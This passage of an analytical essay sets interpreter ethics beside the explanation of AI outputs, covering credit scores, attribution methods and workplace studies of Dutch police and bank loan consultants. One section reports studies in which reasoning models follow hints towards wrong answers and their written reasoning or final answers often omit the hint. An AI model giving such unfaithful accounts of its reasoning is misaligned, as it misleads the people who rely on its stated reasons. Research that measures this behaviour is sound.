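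Under this guidance, a doctor's brusqueness alone doesn't justify stepping in, because the patient may be coping. Another version of NCIHC's *9. Advocacy* gives the example of an extremely rude surgeon. The interpreter conveys the tone, then asks the patient whether to say something. The patient declines, because they want surgical skill from a surgeon and don't care about social skill. But waiting for signs of distress has a drawback too, because by the time they appeared in the HIV case, the doctor might already have explained the treatment options.

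Clifford defends the interpreter by questioning whether fidelity is the only ethical standard. He draws on the translation scholar Anthony Pym, who distinguishes an ethics of representing the original from ethics of serving a client, helping people understand each other, or following accepted norms. In one of Pym's examples, an interpreter introduces German Red Cross workers to Turkish earthquake victims as the "German Red Crescent". The translation is inaccurate, but the victims understand who has come. The trainer's test is to ask what would happen if the patient spoke English. Clifford objects that an English speaker would probably know the health system and have other people to turn to, whereas this patient was a recent widow with few contacts outside her home.

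I think this shows that the patient needed more help than an English speaker would, but it doesn't show that the interpreter had to hide that help from the doctor. Clifford cites a rule from another writer, Solomon, that when a faithful translation would cause problems, the interpreter should tell the clinician what she would like to add, delete or change. Here she would have proposed her gentler wording to the doctor before using it. The patient still wouldn't have known about the change, and would have had to sit through a conversation she couldn't follow while waiting for her result. Solomon also suggests a better way to avoid such moments, which is for clinicians to ask patients at the start of treatment how much they want to hear, and from whom.

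### The Postville prosecutions

Court interpreters cannot use most of these options. The standards for American federal courts limit them to interpreting and forbid them to give legal advice or personal opinions to the people they interpret for. They may still ask a speaker to repeat something or correct their own mistakes, and they must tell the court about anything that prevents them from interpreting accurately. They must not comment publicly on a case they have worked on, even if the information isn't confidential.

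CHIA (2017) treats the interpreter as sharing the healthcare team's interest in the patient's well-being. Courts are stricter because the two sides in a trial have no such common goal, so helping one may hurt the other. Each side is also supposed to have a lawyer to speak for it, so the strict rule depends on the lawyers having enough time to do so.

In May 2008 immigration agents raided a meatpacking plant in Postville, Iowa, and arrested 389 workers, most of them Guatemalan. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against about 300, and temporary courts at a cattle fairground dealt with nearly all of the cases within two weeks. Most defendants received the same offer and had seven days to decide. They could plead guilty to using a false Social Security number, serve five months and accept deportation, or face a charge of aggravated identity theft, which carried at least two years in prison.

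Erik Camayd-Freixas, a professor of Spanish, was one of 26 interpreters at the hearings. The following month he circulated an essay, *Interpreting after the Largest ICE Raid in US History*. He wrote that many defendants did not know what a Social Security number was, and that they pleaded guilty because it was the quickest way back to families who depended on their wages. The *New York Times* reported on the essay in July, and he later testified before a congressional subcommittee.

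The federal standards would have let him tell a judge that a defendant whose first language was Mayan could not follow his Spanish. They did not let him advise anyone about the plea, and on a plain reading they prohibited the essay. California's looser rule for its state courts bars interpreters from discussing the merits of a case only until the litigation ends. NCIHC's Standard 32 would support reporting a pattern of mistreatment, but Kontrimas and colleagues mean reports to people inside the institution, and at Postville those officials were running the process.

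Some court interpreters accused Camayd-Freixas of breaking confidentiality and giving up his impartiality, and feared that lawyers and defendants would stop trusting interpreters. He replied that the cases were closed, so nothing he wrote could influence them. His defenders, including the *New York Times* editorial board, thought the public needed to know how the courts had treated the workers.

The charge of partiality seems weak to me. An interpreter can do the job without favouring anyone and later report that the process was unfair, although reporting it is not neutral. Confidentiality is a more serious objection. The essay left out names, but it described what defendants had told their lawyers through him, and they had not agreed to that. A 2009 Supreme Court ruling in a different case supported his concern about the law. The Court held unanimously that aggravated identity theft requires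 knowing that the number belongs to a real person. Prosecutors might have struggled to prove that against people who did not know what the number was for.

### Two alternatives to fixed roles

Interpreters often describe sensible interventions as "stepping out of role". Llewellyn-Jones and Lee (2013), in *Getting to the Core of Role*, think this shows that something is wrong with the role. They cite a British survey in which Tate and Turner asked sign language interpreters what they would do in awkward situations. In one, a patient had misunderstood the dangers of a drug because patient and doctor were talking at cross-purposes, and 99% would have intervened. In another, a gynaecologist blurted out the sex of a baby to a Deaf woman who did not want to know it, and 77% would have intervened in some way. These cases were imagined, and interpreters may be less willing to intervene in a real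 clinic, but a code that nearly all of them say they would break to prevent a drug accident needs changing.

Llewellyn-Jones and Lee instead propose role-space, which describes an interpreter's behaviour along three axes. Presentation of self is how far interpreters act as a person in the room, for instance by introducing themselves or answering a direct question. Alignment is how far they show understanding and rapport with each speaker. Interaction management is how much they control the conversation, such as who speaks when. An interpreter's position on these axes changes from one assignment to another, and often within the same appointment. A conference interpreter in a booth presents very little of themselves, while one who meets a nervous patient may need to present more at first to gain the patient's trust.

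Llewellyn-Jones and Lee argue that an interpreter who acts like a machine still affects the conversation. In an example from Wadensjö, a midwife and a pregnant woman lost enthusiasm for their conversation because the interpreter did not laugh when they did. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee therefore want interpreters to be "bi-partial", understanding and valuing both points of view and conveying each faithfully. This is close to impartiality as the word is used here. Role-space describes an interpreter's manner well and explains why a silent, stiff interpreter can spoil an appointment. It helps less when a physician states the wrong dose, because an interpreter's position on the three axes does not settle whether a danger is serious enough to mention.

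The demand-control schema, which Robyn Dean and Robert Pollard adapted from research on stress at work, deals more directly with such decisions. A demand is anything in the assignment that calls for a response, and it may come from the setting, the people, the way they speak or the interpreter's own reactions. A control is anything the interpreter can use to respond, before, during or after the assignment. Interpreters compare controls by their likely consequences, including any new demands they create. Controls range from conservative, with little intervention, to liberal, with more. Going too far in either direction can be unethical, so an interpreter who does nothing has to justify that choice too.

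In the HIV case, the demands include a frightened patient, a hurried doctor and the interpreter's wish to protect the patient. Repeating the doctor's bluntness may leave the patient unable to follow what comes next. The softer wording may prevent that, but the doctor won't know he needs to slow down. Asking him to pause would alert him to the problem, but it takes time he doesn't think he has. I would therefore ask him to pause, though another interpreter might predict different consequences and choose the softer wording.

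That is also the main difficulty with the schema. Interpreters have to predict consequences in seconds, often without medical or legal training, and the people relying on them cannot know in advance what an interpreter will decide. NCIHC is nevertheless moving towards this approach. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, which credits Dean's research, describes the draft code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed" and tells interpreters to consider outcomes in context. The draft still requires strong evidence before interpreters advocate, so they would use their judgement within limits.

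### Whom an interpreter's judgement serves

Some critics think these reforms pay too little attention to power. Marianacci, in *I know*, argues that when a public institution deals with a marginalised person, an interpreter who doesn't intervene helps the institution. For example, if a doctor gives written instructions to a patient who may be unable to read them, an interpreter who notices and says nothing lets the patient leave without usable advice. Marianacci proposes allyship, which means understanding how a group is disadvantaged and acting against that disadvantage. She distinguishes it from advocacy, which can silence people when an interpreter speaks for them. An interpreter acting as an ally is supposed to use their power to help the patient speak for themselves.

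She tested the idea in conversations with four Spanish-speaking users of interpreters in New Zealand, followed by a group discussion that included interpreters. One man, Alberto, thought an interpreter should side with whoever needed the appointment more, which at the doctor's means the patient. He called it "ridiculous" for an interpreter to follow protocol whatever happened. A woman said she had mistrusted an interpreter who was "very dry". Four people are too few to represent users in general, and much of what they praised was warmth, which an interpreter can show while relaying every word. But two also complained that interpreters would not share notes or repeat information unless the clinician was present. The interpreters may have been trying to avoid private conversations, but the patients felt they were refusing to help.

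The evidence on how interpreters use their discretion is less encouraging. The linguist Brad Davidson recorded Spanish-speaking patients and their doctors at a Californian hospital clinic for a study published in 2000. The hospital's interpreters conveyed much of what people said, but they sometimes answered patients' questions themselves and kept some complaints from the doctor. Davidson concluded that they were acting partly as gatekeepers for the institution, keeping the interview on track and the doctor on schedule. Clifford reports that Claudia Angelelli found similar behaviour in 392 interpreted encounters she recorded at another Californian hospital, where interpreters controlled the conversation and sometimes took over one party's part in it. Marianacci herself cites Wadensjö's finding that interpreters tend to reinforce the institution's perspective when laypeople struggle with bureaucratic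 language.

Supporters of allyship can treat Davidson's findings as a reason for interpreters to become more aware of power, while defenders of the conduit rule can treat them as a reason to give interpreters less discretion. The findings count against assuming that interpreters who use their own judgement will use it to help the weaker party, particularly when the institution employs them and needs them at the next appointment. They count less against open intervention, because the interpreters did much of their filtering without telling anyone. Doctors could not answer questions they never heard, and patients could easily have assumed that the interpreter's answers came from the doctor.

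## What an explanation of an AI output must be faithful to

Interpreters disagree about when to depart from a speaker's message, but they rarely doubt what the message is. If an interpreter translates a doctor's sentence, a colleague can later check the translation against the original. A loan officer who reads "refused" off a screen can relay that word just as faithfully. But when the customer asks why, the officer may have no original explanation to relay.

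### How far the comparison with interpreting holds

Interpreters understand the speaker's language, but loan officers usually can't see how a model reached its score. Even when a second program gives the officer reasons to read out, the officer can't tell whether they match what the model did.

Speakers can also object when an interpreter gets them wrong. A doctor who knows a little Spanish may notice a mistranslation, and one who knows none may notice that the patient's reply makes no sense. A credit model provides no such check, because it produces the same score whatever the officer tells the customer about it. Officers can ask a language model follow-up questions, but each reply is another output and may be no more reliable than the first. Officers do have one advantage over interpreters, which is that a bank can run an application again with one entry changed. Nobody can rerun a consultation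 to find out what the doctor would have said about a slightly different patient.

Interpreters owe accuracy to both parties, partly because errors can harm either one. A patient may get the wrong treatment if the interpreter mistranslates their symptoms, and a doctor may be blamed for mistranslated advice. A credit model isn't harmed when a loan officer misreports its output. It is an open question whether a sophisticated language model could have interests of its own, but even if it did, we would need a further argument that misreporting its reasons harms them. So the officer owes accuracy to the customer, who needs to know what happened, and to the bank, which is responsible for the decision.

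One reason to relay neutrally is respect for speakers, who are entitled to put things their own way. That reason is weaker here, because an officer who openly questions a score overrides no one's right to speak, except perhaps the bank's. The objection to changing a score without saying so still applies in full, because customers can't check what the officer tells them.

### The output, the process and the facts

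An explanation can be faithful to the output (what the system returned), to the process (how the system arrived at it) or to the facts of the case (what is true of the customer). A simple points-based credit score shows how an explanation can be faithful to one of these but not the others.

Suppose every loan applicant starts with 600 points and needs 580 to be approved. A customer gains 40 points for income, loses 70 for a missed payment and loses 50 for a recent move. That leaves 520, so the system refuses the loan. A loan officer who says only "the system turned down your application" has reported the output correctly but hasn't explained it. If the officer adds "because your income is too low", most people would believe it, but it is false, since income raised the score. Some loan consultants invent reasons like this.

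The officer could instead list the points. That would be accurate, but the customer might conclude that the missed payment and the move mattered about equally, when recalculating without each of them shows that they didn't.

| Application | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 600 + 40 − 70 − 50 | 520 | Refusal |
| Without the missed payment | 600 + 40 − 50 | 590 | Approval |
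| Without the recent move | 600 + 40 − 70 | 570 | Refusal |

The move lowered the customer's score by 50 points but made no difference to the decision. "You lost points for moving" and "you would have got the loan if you hadn't moved" are both claims about the process, and only the first is true. If an officer mentions the move without explaining this, the customer could think that waiting a year and reapplying would be enough.

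Now suppose that the customer paid on time and the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake. "The system refused you because you missed a payment" is a fair account of the process, because that entry caused the refusal, but it is false about the customer. An officer who goes by the facts alone might say "you qualify for this loan". That is right under the bank's rules, since the corrected score is 590, but it misreports the output, which is still a refusal. The officer can be faithful to the output, the process and the facts by stating each separately: the system refused the application, it did so because the bank's records show a missed payment, and that record is wrong.

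The customer is more likely than the officer to spot such a mistake, but only if the officer names the missed payment. A customer who is told "your income is too low" has no reason to look for a receipt.

### Why a breakdown is only an approximation

In the points score, a missed payment lowers the total by 70 points whatever else is in the file. In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. When it does, there is no fixed number of points to report, and someone has to choose how to divide the result among the factors.

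A popular method uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a reference profile, such as an approved applicant, and replaces its details with the customer's, one at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the score. Because the amounts depend on the order of the replacements, the method averages them over every possible order. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a version for choosing the reasons that lenders give rejected applicants, and the bank later applied for a patent.

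Shanklin, Němeček and Biega test this procedure on an invented applicant in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the file. Whichever of the two interacting factors is added second gets the whole 4, so averaging over the orders gives them 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If the bank had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

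Ranking factors by how much the output changes when each one is removed would work in this case but fail in others. Some models apply a penalty if either of two problems is present. When both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can rank explanations of the same applicant's score differently. One test removes the named factor and measures how far the score falls. By that test, heavy credit use (a fall of 4) is a better explanation than late payments (a fall of 3). Another test keeps only the named factor and measures how much of the score remains. By that test, late payments are the better explanation, since they add 3 on their own and heavy credit use adds nothing. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three prominent tests can contradict each other in this way. They conclude that the right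 test depends on what the explanation is for. For a customer who wants to know what to correct, the removal test seems more relevant.

An explanation also depends on the reference profile, meaning the cases with which it compares the one being explained. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit applications and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs by comparing the applicants with people who had narrowly passed. When they switched to narrow passers whose records were more like the applicant's own, the leading reason changed for 32% of the rejected applicants, although the model and the applications were the same. Replacing the model's estimates with the true risks changed it for only about 7%.

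One of their applicants had a seriously late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The late payment was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with applicants in general who had narrowly passed, but credit use was the leading reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit on average. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. Both reasons are true of the applicant, and American lending rules, which require accurate reasons, allow more than one kind of comparison. But an officer who sees one reason on a screen can't tell that another comparison would have produced the other.

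### Tests of feature attributions

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the result. SHAP is a family of these methods based on Shapley values. LIME instead fits a simple stand-in model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that what is true of the stand-in may not be true of the original.

The usual test is to delete the inputs that a method ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) applied this test to six models that predict how freight will travel. Deleting SHAP's top five inputs changed 22.5% of predictions and deleting LIME's changed 17.8%, compared with 5.2% for five inputs chosen at random. The attributions clearly contained real information about the models. Still, most predictions did not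 change, perhaps because the remaining inputs supported the same prediction.

Results depend heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how well each method ranked the inputs, on a scale where random rankings get about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, apparently because the wine inputs were chemical properties that tend to vary together. Credit records are likely to cause similar trouble, since late payments, inquiries and heavy credit use can all be signs of the same financial stress.

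Deletion tests can also be hard to interpret. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), removing the top 3 inputs of a model built from decision trees changed its predictions by nearly the same amount as removing 82. The model may have relied almost entirely on those 3 inputs, or the test may have failed to distinguish important inputs from unimportant ones.

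Researchers can judge an attribution more easily when they already know how the model works. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks for this purpose. In one, the weight of an input such as salary depends on another input, such as whether the client is old or young. In another, one input cancels a second, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. When they tested common methods on these networks, they found a discrepancy in a popular software library's implementation of one method. A bank could therefore give customers the wrong reasons even if it chose a sound method.

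*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied the same idea to a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by one known edit. When the edit inserted something, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the internal features that had changed, scoring 0.79 where guessing would score 0.5. When the edit removed something, it scored 0.52. The experiment didn't include credit models, so it doesn't show whether they have a similar weakness. It would matter if they did, because lenders can reject an application when something is missing, such as a long credit history.

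An officer also cannot assume that an accurate model comes with accurate reasons. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three attribution methods on 32 datasets and found that the quality of the explanations did not always match how well the model predicted.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

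Reasoning models are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. This written reasoning does not always include what influenced the answer, so it may not remove the need for a separate explanation program. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

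Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the hints that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend on the method. A different grading procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young found 74.8%, probably partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Larger models did not do noticeably better, though they did in the experiment where models edited an input until their own prediction changed. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

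A rough keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. This result is more worrying for someone explaining an output, because many people read only the answer. If a loan officer asks an AI assistant to assess an application and mentions that the branch manager is inclined to refuse it, the assistant may recommend refusal and give the customer's debts as the reason. The officer would then pass on that reason in good faith, unaware that the remark about the manager had changed the recommendation.

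*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways an unmentioned hint might work. It could push the model into plainly illogical reasoning, or add a slight bias that builds up over many steps. In the second case, the written steps might show how the model actually reached its answer, and the account would be incomplete rather than invented. That is a fair defence of the reasoning as evidence about the model, but it helps the customer less, because the debts may have counted against the application, as the house move did in the points score, without deciding it.

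### What affected people want to know

A faithful explanation may not answer the customer's question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, showed 316 online participants AI scores for people applying for a higher credit-card limit. One group saw only a chart of how much each factor contributed to the score. They answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it didn't, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time and otherwise gave an answer.

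The researchers had seen the same thing in interviews with nine people. One reasoned that three factors had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But the chart did not show that the values were low or that they should be increased. A high number of late payments would also contribute negatively, and increasing that number would not help.

In the online study, participants who could question a chatbot mostly asked for information that their chart did not contain. A language model classified 77.5% of their queries this way. Among these queries, people with the contributions chart most often asked what the applicant could change. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which consulted experts on explanations under European data protection law, found that even naming a change may not be enough. One method suggested a change in the person's circumstances,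 but the experts found it unclear how any other change would affect the decision.

People also ask about much more than their own result. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people ask whatever they liked about either a system that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that monitored older people's health. Most participants were job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees or care workers. Of their 388 questions, 187 were about the system itself, such as which details it considered and what mistakes it made, though a list of sample questions prompted many of these. Another 89 were about how people would use it, 69 about its background, including why anyone wanted to introduce it, and 43 about its data. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

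Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case. But the participants were voting on whether to adopt it, not reacting to a decision about themselves. Someone who has just been refused a loan would probably start by asking about their own case.

Explainers have needs of their own. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI recommendations on drug doses and course placements. They catalogued 60 actions these professionals wanted to take in response, including opening the patient's record, calling a pharmacist and speaking to another teacher. Checks like these can show explainers that a recommendation rests on a wrong fact, which they could not learn from even the most faithful account of the model's process alone.

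Xuan and colleagues also tested a remedy. Some participants used a chatbot that pointed out when the chart couldn't answer their question. Afterwards, without the chatbot, they recognised such questions 49.7% of the time. The rate was 65.7% for another group, whose chatbot also supplied an explanation that did contain the answer. A bank officer could do the same by telling the customer that the points show what counted against the application, not what would get it approved, and then rerunning the application without the missed payment.

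## What human explainers do in workplaces

Explainers who cannot find out a model's reasons, or cannot make sense of them, still have to tell the recipient something. Researchers have observed such explainers listing outputs without comment, adding guesses about the causes, and quietly replacing the AI's advice with their own. The same people often changed their approach as they learned what their recipients would accept.

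### Crime predictions in the Dutch police

For *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) followed a Dutch police department of about 15 "intelligence officers", office staff who supplied local police managers with information, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed their work for 565 hours and conducted 33 interviews with them, police managers, patrol officers and data scientists. She later published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, where the "king" refers to the intelligence officers.

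They had to explain the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are likely over the coming week. It divides the country into squares 125 metres on each side and the day into four-hour blocks. Police data scientists built it with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and turns the total into a probability. The 47 inputs included the average house price in a square and the time since its last burglary. Squares with a high enough risk appeared in colour on a map.

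The managers who decided where to send patrols thought the crime-prediction software was too complex for them and left it to the intelligence officers. Until then, these officers had mostly looked things up in police databases on request. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) quotes a data scientist who said the officers would "collect all data, print it, put a staple in it" and hand it to their boss. After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy suggested that the officers should also work out why the system had predicted each crime. The data scientists agreed, but did not think the officers needed to understand the model to do so.

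At first the officers relayed the predictions without filtering them. Every week they clicked through 168 combinations of crime type and time block and typed each prediction into a document as, for example, "burglary, Monday, between 12:00 and 16:00", followed by the neighbourhood. They were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true. One assumed that the managers would "probably know what's behind the predictions".

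The managers did not know, and they hardly used the lists. An overview could contain 28 time blocks and 56 locations without indicating what might be causing the crimes. One manager said that if the predictions were too broad, "we are quick to ignore them". A researcher who scored these lists the way accuracy studies score interpreters would have found very little wrong with them.

#### Adding causes

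The officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three reasons would help. The data scientists answered that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. They supplied a list of the model's inputs, but it did not show which ones had affected the prediction for a particular square.

Waardenburg concludes that the gap between the model and human understanding could not be bridged, but this is hard to accept for a logistic regression, which normally works much like the points-based credit score discussed earlier. The data scientists could probably have listed the largest contributions to each prediction. The list would have needed careful interpretation, since many of the inputs overlap and an input such as a high house price can predict burglaries without causing them. The obstacle seems to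 have been as much organisational as mathematical, since the data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

The missing reasons mattered because they affected what the police should do. One officer explained that patrols could drive around a square that was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, it made more sense to warn them to improve their locks.

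The officers investigated without help from the data scientists and found what looks like a real fault in the software. It often predicted burglaries in the morning. In police reports, people who had been out all day could only give a period for the burglary, such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that the software counted only the start of that period. If they were right, managers who followed the predictions could be sending patrols hours too early. The officers proposed another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". Another officer reported that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, but the lead developer insisted that the place was a parking area.

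This was open criticism, backed by evidence and addressed to the people who could correct the software. After the criticism failed, the officers put more effort into learning what the police wanted. They printed out predictions and asked patrol officers what might explain them. They also asked managers how much detail to include, and the managers answered "as little as possible". The officers cut the average of 28 time blocks to five and the 56 locations to two.

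The officers who chose which burglary predictions to pass on had no reliable way to do so. They deleted predictions for places with no burglaries the week before, which would remove many of the warnings that managers could not have worked out themselves. But Waardenburg and colleagues also describe an officer who, with a colleague, picked two new hotspots over two familiar ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the usual places. The managers and patrols saw only the results of these choices, just as the doctors in Davidson's hospital study heard only the complaints that interpreters chose to pass on.

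The officers also added possible causes, such as "mainly student houses", outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts. These details could be true of the neighbourhood and still misrepresent why the software had coloured the square.

Sometimes the intelligence officers added suspects to the predictions. In June 2018 the software predicted a high level of public nuisance, and an intelligence officer searched the police databases for someone who might be connected. She put the man she found on the slide for the patrol briefing. Several patrol officers said he was a much "tougher guy" and that it was ridiculous to watch him for mere nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link".

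The data scientists had kept data on individuals out of the system to prevent profiling. Intelligence officers undid that protection by adding suspects by hand, although the lead developer had encouraged them to suggest who might be responsible. Waardenburg and colleagues found that these additions looked like part of the algorithm's output, and that patrol officers came to trust the algorithm more even as intelligence officers put more of their own judgement into what it appeared to recommend. One patrol officer distrusted the advice of neighbourhood officers because they were "subjective", and preferred what he took to be the data.

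#### Replacing the predictions

Eventually the intelligence officers stopped basing their advice on the software. Their head of department had told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". The local IT desk built them an Excel tool for storing, coding and analysing police reports. It couldn't make predictions, but the officers could see how it produced its results. It also calculated the times of crimes from the whole period in which each could have happened, which may well have been an improvement. The officers now looked for problems themselves and sometimes checked afterwards whether the software's predictions matched what they had found.

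Managers received a single slide with a recommendation and no source. One slide advised them to test drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, mainly at certain locations. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations and usually did what the slide recommended. They did not know that the officers had replaced the software's predictions. The head of department had told his staff to "keep these choices away from police management", who only needed clear advice. One manager still said that the system, CAS, gave direction to police work, but an intelligence officer told Waardenburg, "We don't refer to CAS anymore".

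The managers contributed to this by showing so little interest in where the advice came from. The officers were still substituting their own advice for the software's, even if theirs was better, which it may have been. Waardenburg did not compare either set of advice with the crimes that followed, and the secrecy made it harder for the police to do so. If burglaries fell, managers could credit software that had not guided the patrols. The data scientists had also lost contact with the people most likely to notice the software's faults.

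Managers had already given the algorithm credit it may not have deserved. While the intelligence officers were still selecting and annotating predictions, burglaries fell by 47% in a year and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. In internal messages, managers attributed the fall largely to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that burglars may have been moving into cybercrime. Some of the fall was probably also luck, since the award went to the station with the largest reduction. And since managers had been seeing only the predictions that the intelligence officers selected, they could not tell from the fall whether the software or the selection had helped.

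Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on what such explainers may do and monitoring them closely, so that they don't go from interpreting predictions to replacing them. Limits alone would not have helped the officers who found the timing problem, because they needed someone to act on it. She also recommends that developers and the people who use the predictions work together from the start, which might have helped. She watched daily work at only one station, but she also attended meetings of intelligence officers from across the country, and by the end of her fieldwork these officers were collectively stressing the need to replace predictions.

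### Three workplaces where staff could not overrule the AI

The intelligence officers could drop the software's predictions because nobody checked whether they used them. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied people with much less freedom. Each researcher had followed a different workplace for two to six years: a German bank, a company that develops plant varieties, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, managers had handed a decision to predictive AI. The staff who used to make that decision could not easily overrule the AI but still had to explain its decisions. The researchers compared their findings and identified four practices.

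| Practice | What explainers do with the AI's output | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hide it and give reasons based on their own expertise | Loan consultants throughout, seed sorters at first |
| Showcasing | Display it prominently and keep their own judgement out | Recruiters at first |
| Enhancing | Show it and add what they have learned about its meaning | Seed sorters later |
| Calibrating | Adjust it so that it seems to explain itself | Recruiters later |

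#### Loan consultants

Consultants at the bank used to decide on loans themselves, within industry rules, and could approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate. From 2017 they entered the customer's details and clicked a button to get the AI's decision. For each refusal, it produced a page of bullet points that approximated the reasons. The consultants often found these baffling. One wanted to know how a person with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

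The consultants kept the computer screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own. One told the researchers that it was "quite convenient" to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?" The researchers also observed a consultant telling a customer that the bank had refused him because of his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant maintained that there must be a negative entry he did not know about, and the customer gave up, saying, "Mhm, okay, weird." Mayer and colleagues list a bad credit history among the consultants' stock reasons, so the entry may never have existed.

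Customers who believe such an explanation could waste time looking for the entry and never question the real reason, though some may have had good grounds to question it. When the page gave low income as the reason but the consultant could see that the income was above average, the data or the model might have been wrong. The consultant could have told the customer that the stated reason looked mistaken, but instead invented a more believable one and so concealed the best argument for a review. European borrowers now have a right to a clear explanation of automated credit assessments, and an invented reason hardly satisfies that right.

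The consultants hid the output mainly to protect their own position rather than to help the customer. They feared that customers would apply online if they saw how little the consultant contributed, and one spoke of "rationalizing myself out of the equation". This fear gives explainers a reason to make an output sound more like their own work than it is. Hiding the output may not have protected the consultants. By 2025 the bank's management was worried that customers would see no value in a personal consultation and go straight to a digital bank.

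#### Seed sorters

The seed sorters began by masking too. They used to judge seed by looking at it and rubbing it between their hands, then chose from 150 sorting criteria. The new machines scanned each seed with X-rays and other imaging and sorted it at once, so the sorters had no time to intervene. The sorters received a graph and a list of the dominant features in each batch. Their audience was the supply chain managers, who decided which buyer should get which seed.

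One sorter admitted giving managers the seeds' colour or size as the reason "even if that was not the reason from the model". When a manager phoned to ask why the machine had rejected so much of a batch, the sorter hesitated, glanced at the graph and said it was probably discolouration. Later that week the manager complained at a team meeting that colour was not enough information to plan where to send the seed.

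Complaints like this led the sorters to study the machines' images. They noticed recurring patterns and began to connect them with how the seed grew. A sorter who used to say "color" could now point to part of an image and say it might mean some of the seeds would come up late. Sorters and managers began to meet every week, and the sorters asked where each batch was going so they knew what to look for. They also ran small projects to test whether features in the images matched results in the field.

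This comes closest to the open kind of critical intermediary, because managers could see the AI's output and the sorters presented the interpretation as their own. How the seed grew also provided some check on the sorters' knowledge that didn't depend on the model. One sorter said he had disagreed with the machine's choices and later heard from buyers that the seed was good. But the sorters could still be wrong about why the machine had rejected a seed, because even if a pattern predicts late growth, the model may have responded to something else.

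The managers valued the new explanations partly because they helped in disputes with buyers. If a buyer complained, a manager would ask a sorter for "proof" that the seed had been good, and sometimes used the answer to refuse a refund. The buyer was the person affected, but the explanation came from employees of the company that had sold the seed, so it could favour the company even if it was open about its sources. One sorter said the purpose of teaching managers to read the images was to show them "how we do it and why we are right".

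#### Recruiters

The recruiters started from a weaker position because senior managers believed they were better judges of who would succeed in the business, and often rejected the recruiters' choices. So when an AI tool began selecting candidates for interview in 2018, the recruiters welcomed it as a source of facts that managers would find harder to dismiss. Instead of CVs and motivation letters, the recruiters now saw personality scores and a word cloud of each candidate's main traits.

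Recruiters put the AI outputs straight into their presentations. One told managers that a candidate had "a super good AI score" and that the word cloud showed her to be assertive but modest. Another privately had "no clue why these traits were chosen" and could not tell whether they were the candidate's strongest or weakest. This was almost pure relaying, and it impressed managers until they tried to use the information. In one discussion, a manager asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, and the recruiter said it was low. The manager asked why, explaining that the number was hard to understand without a comparison.

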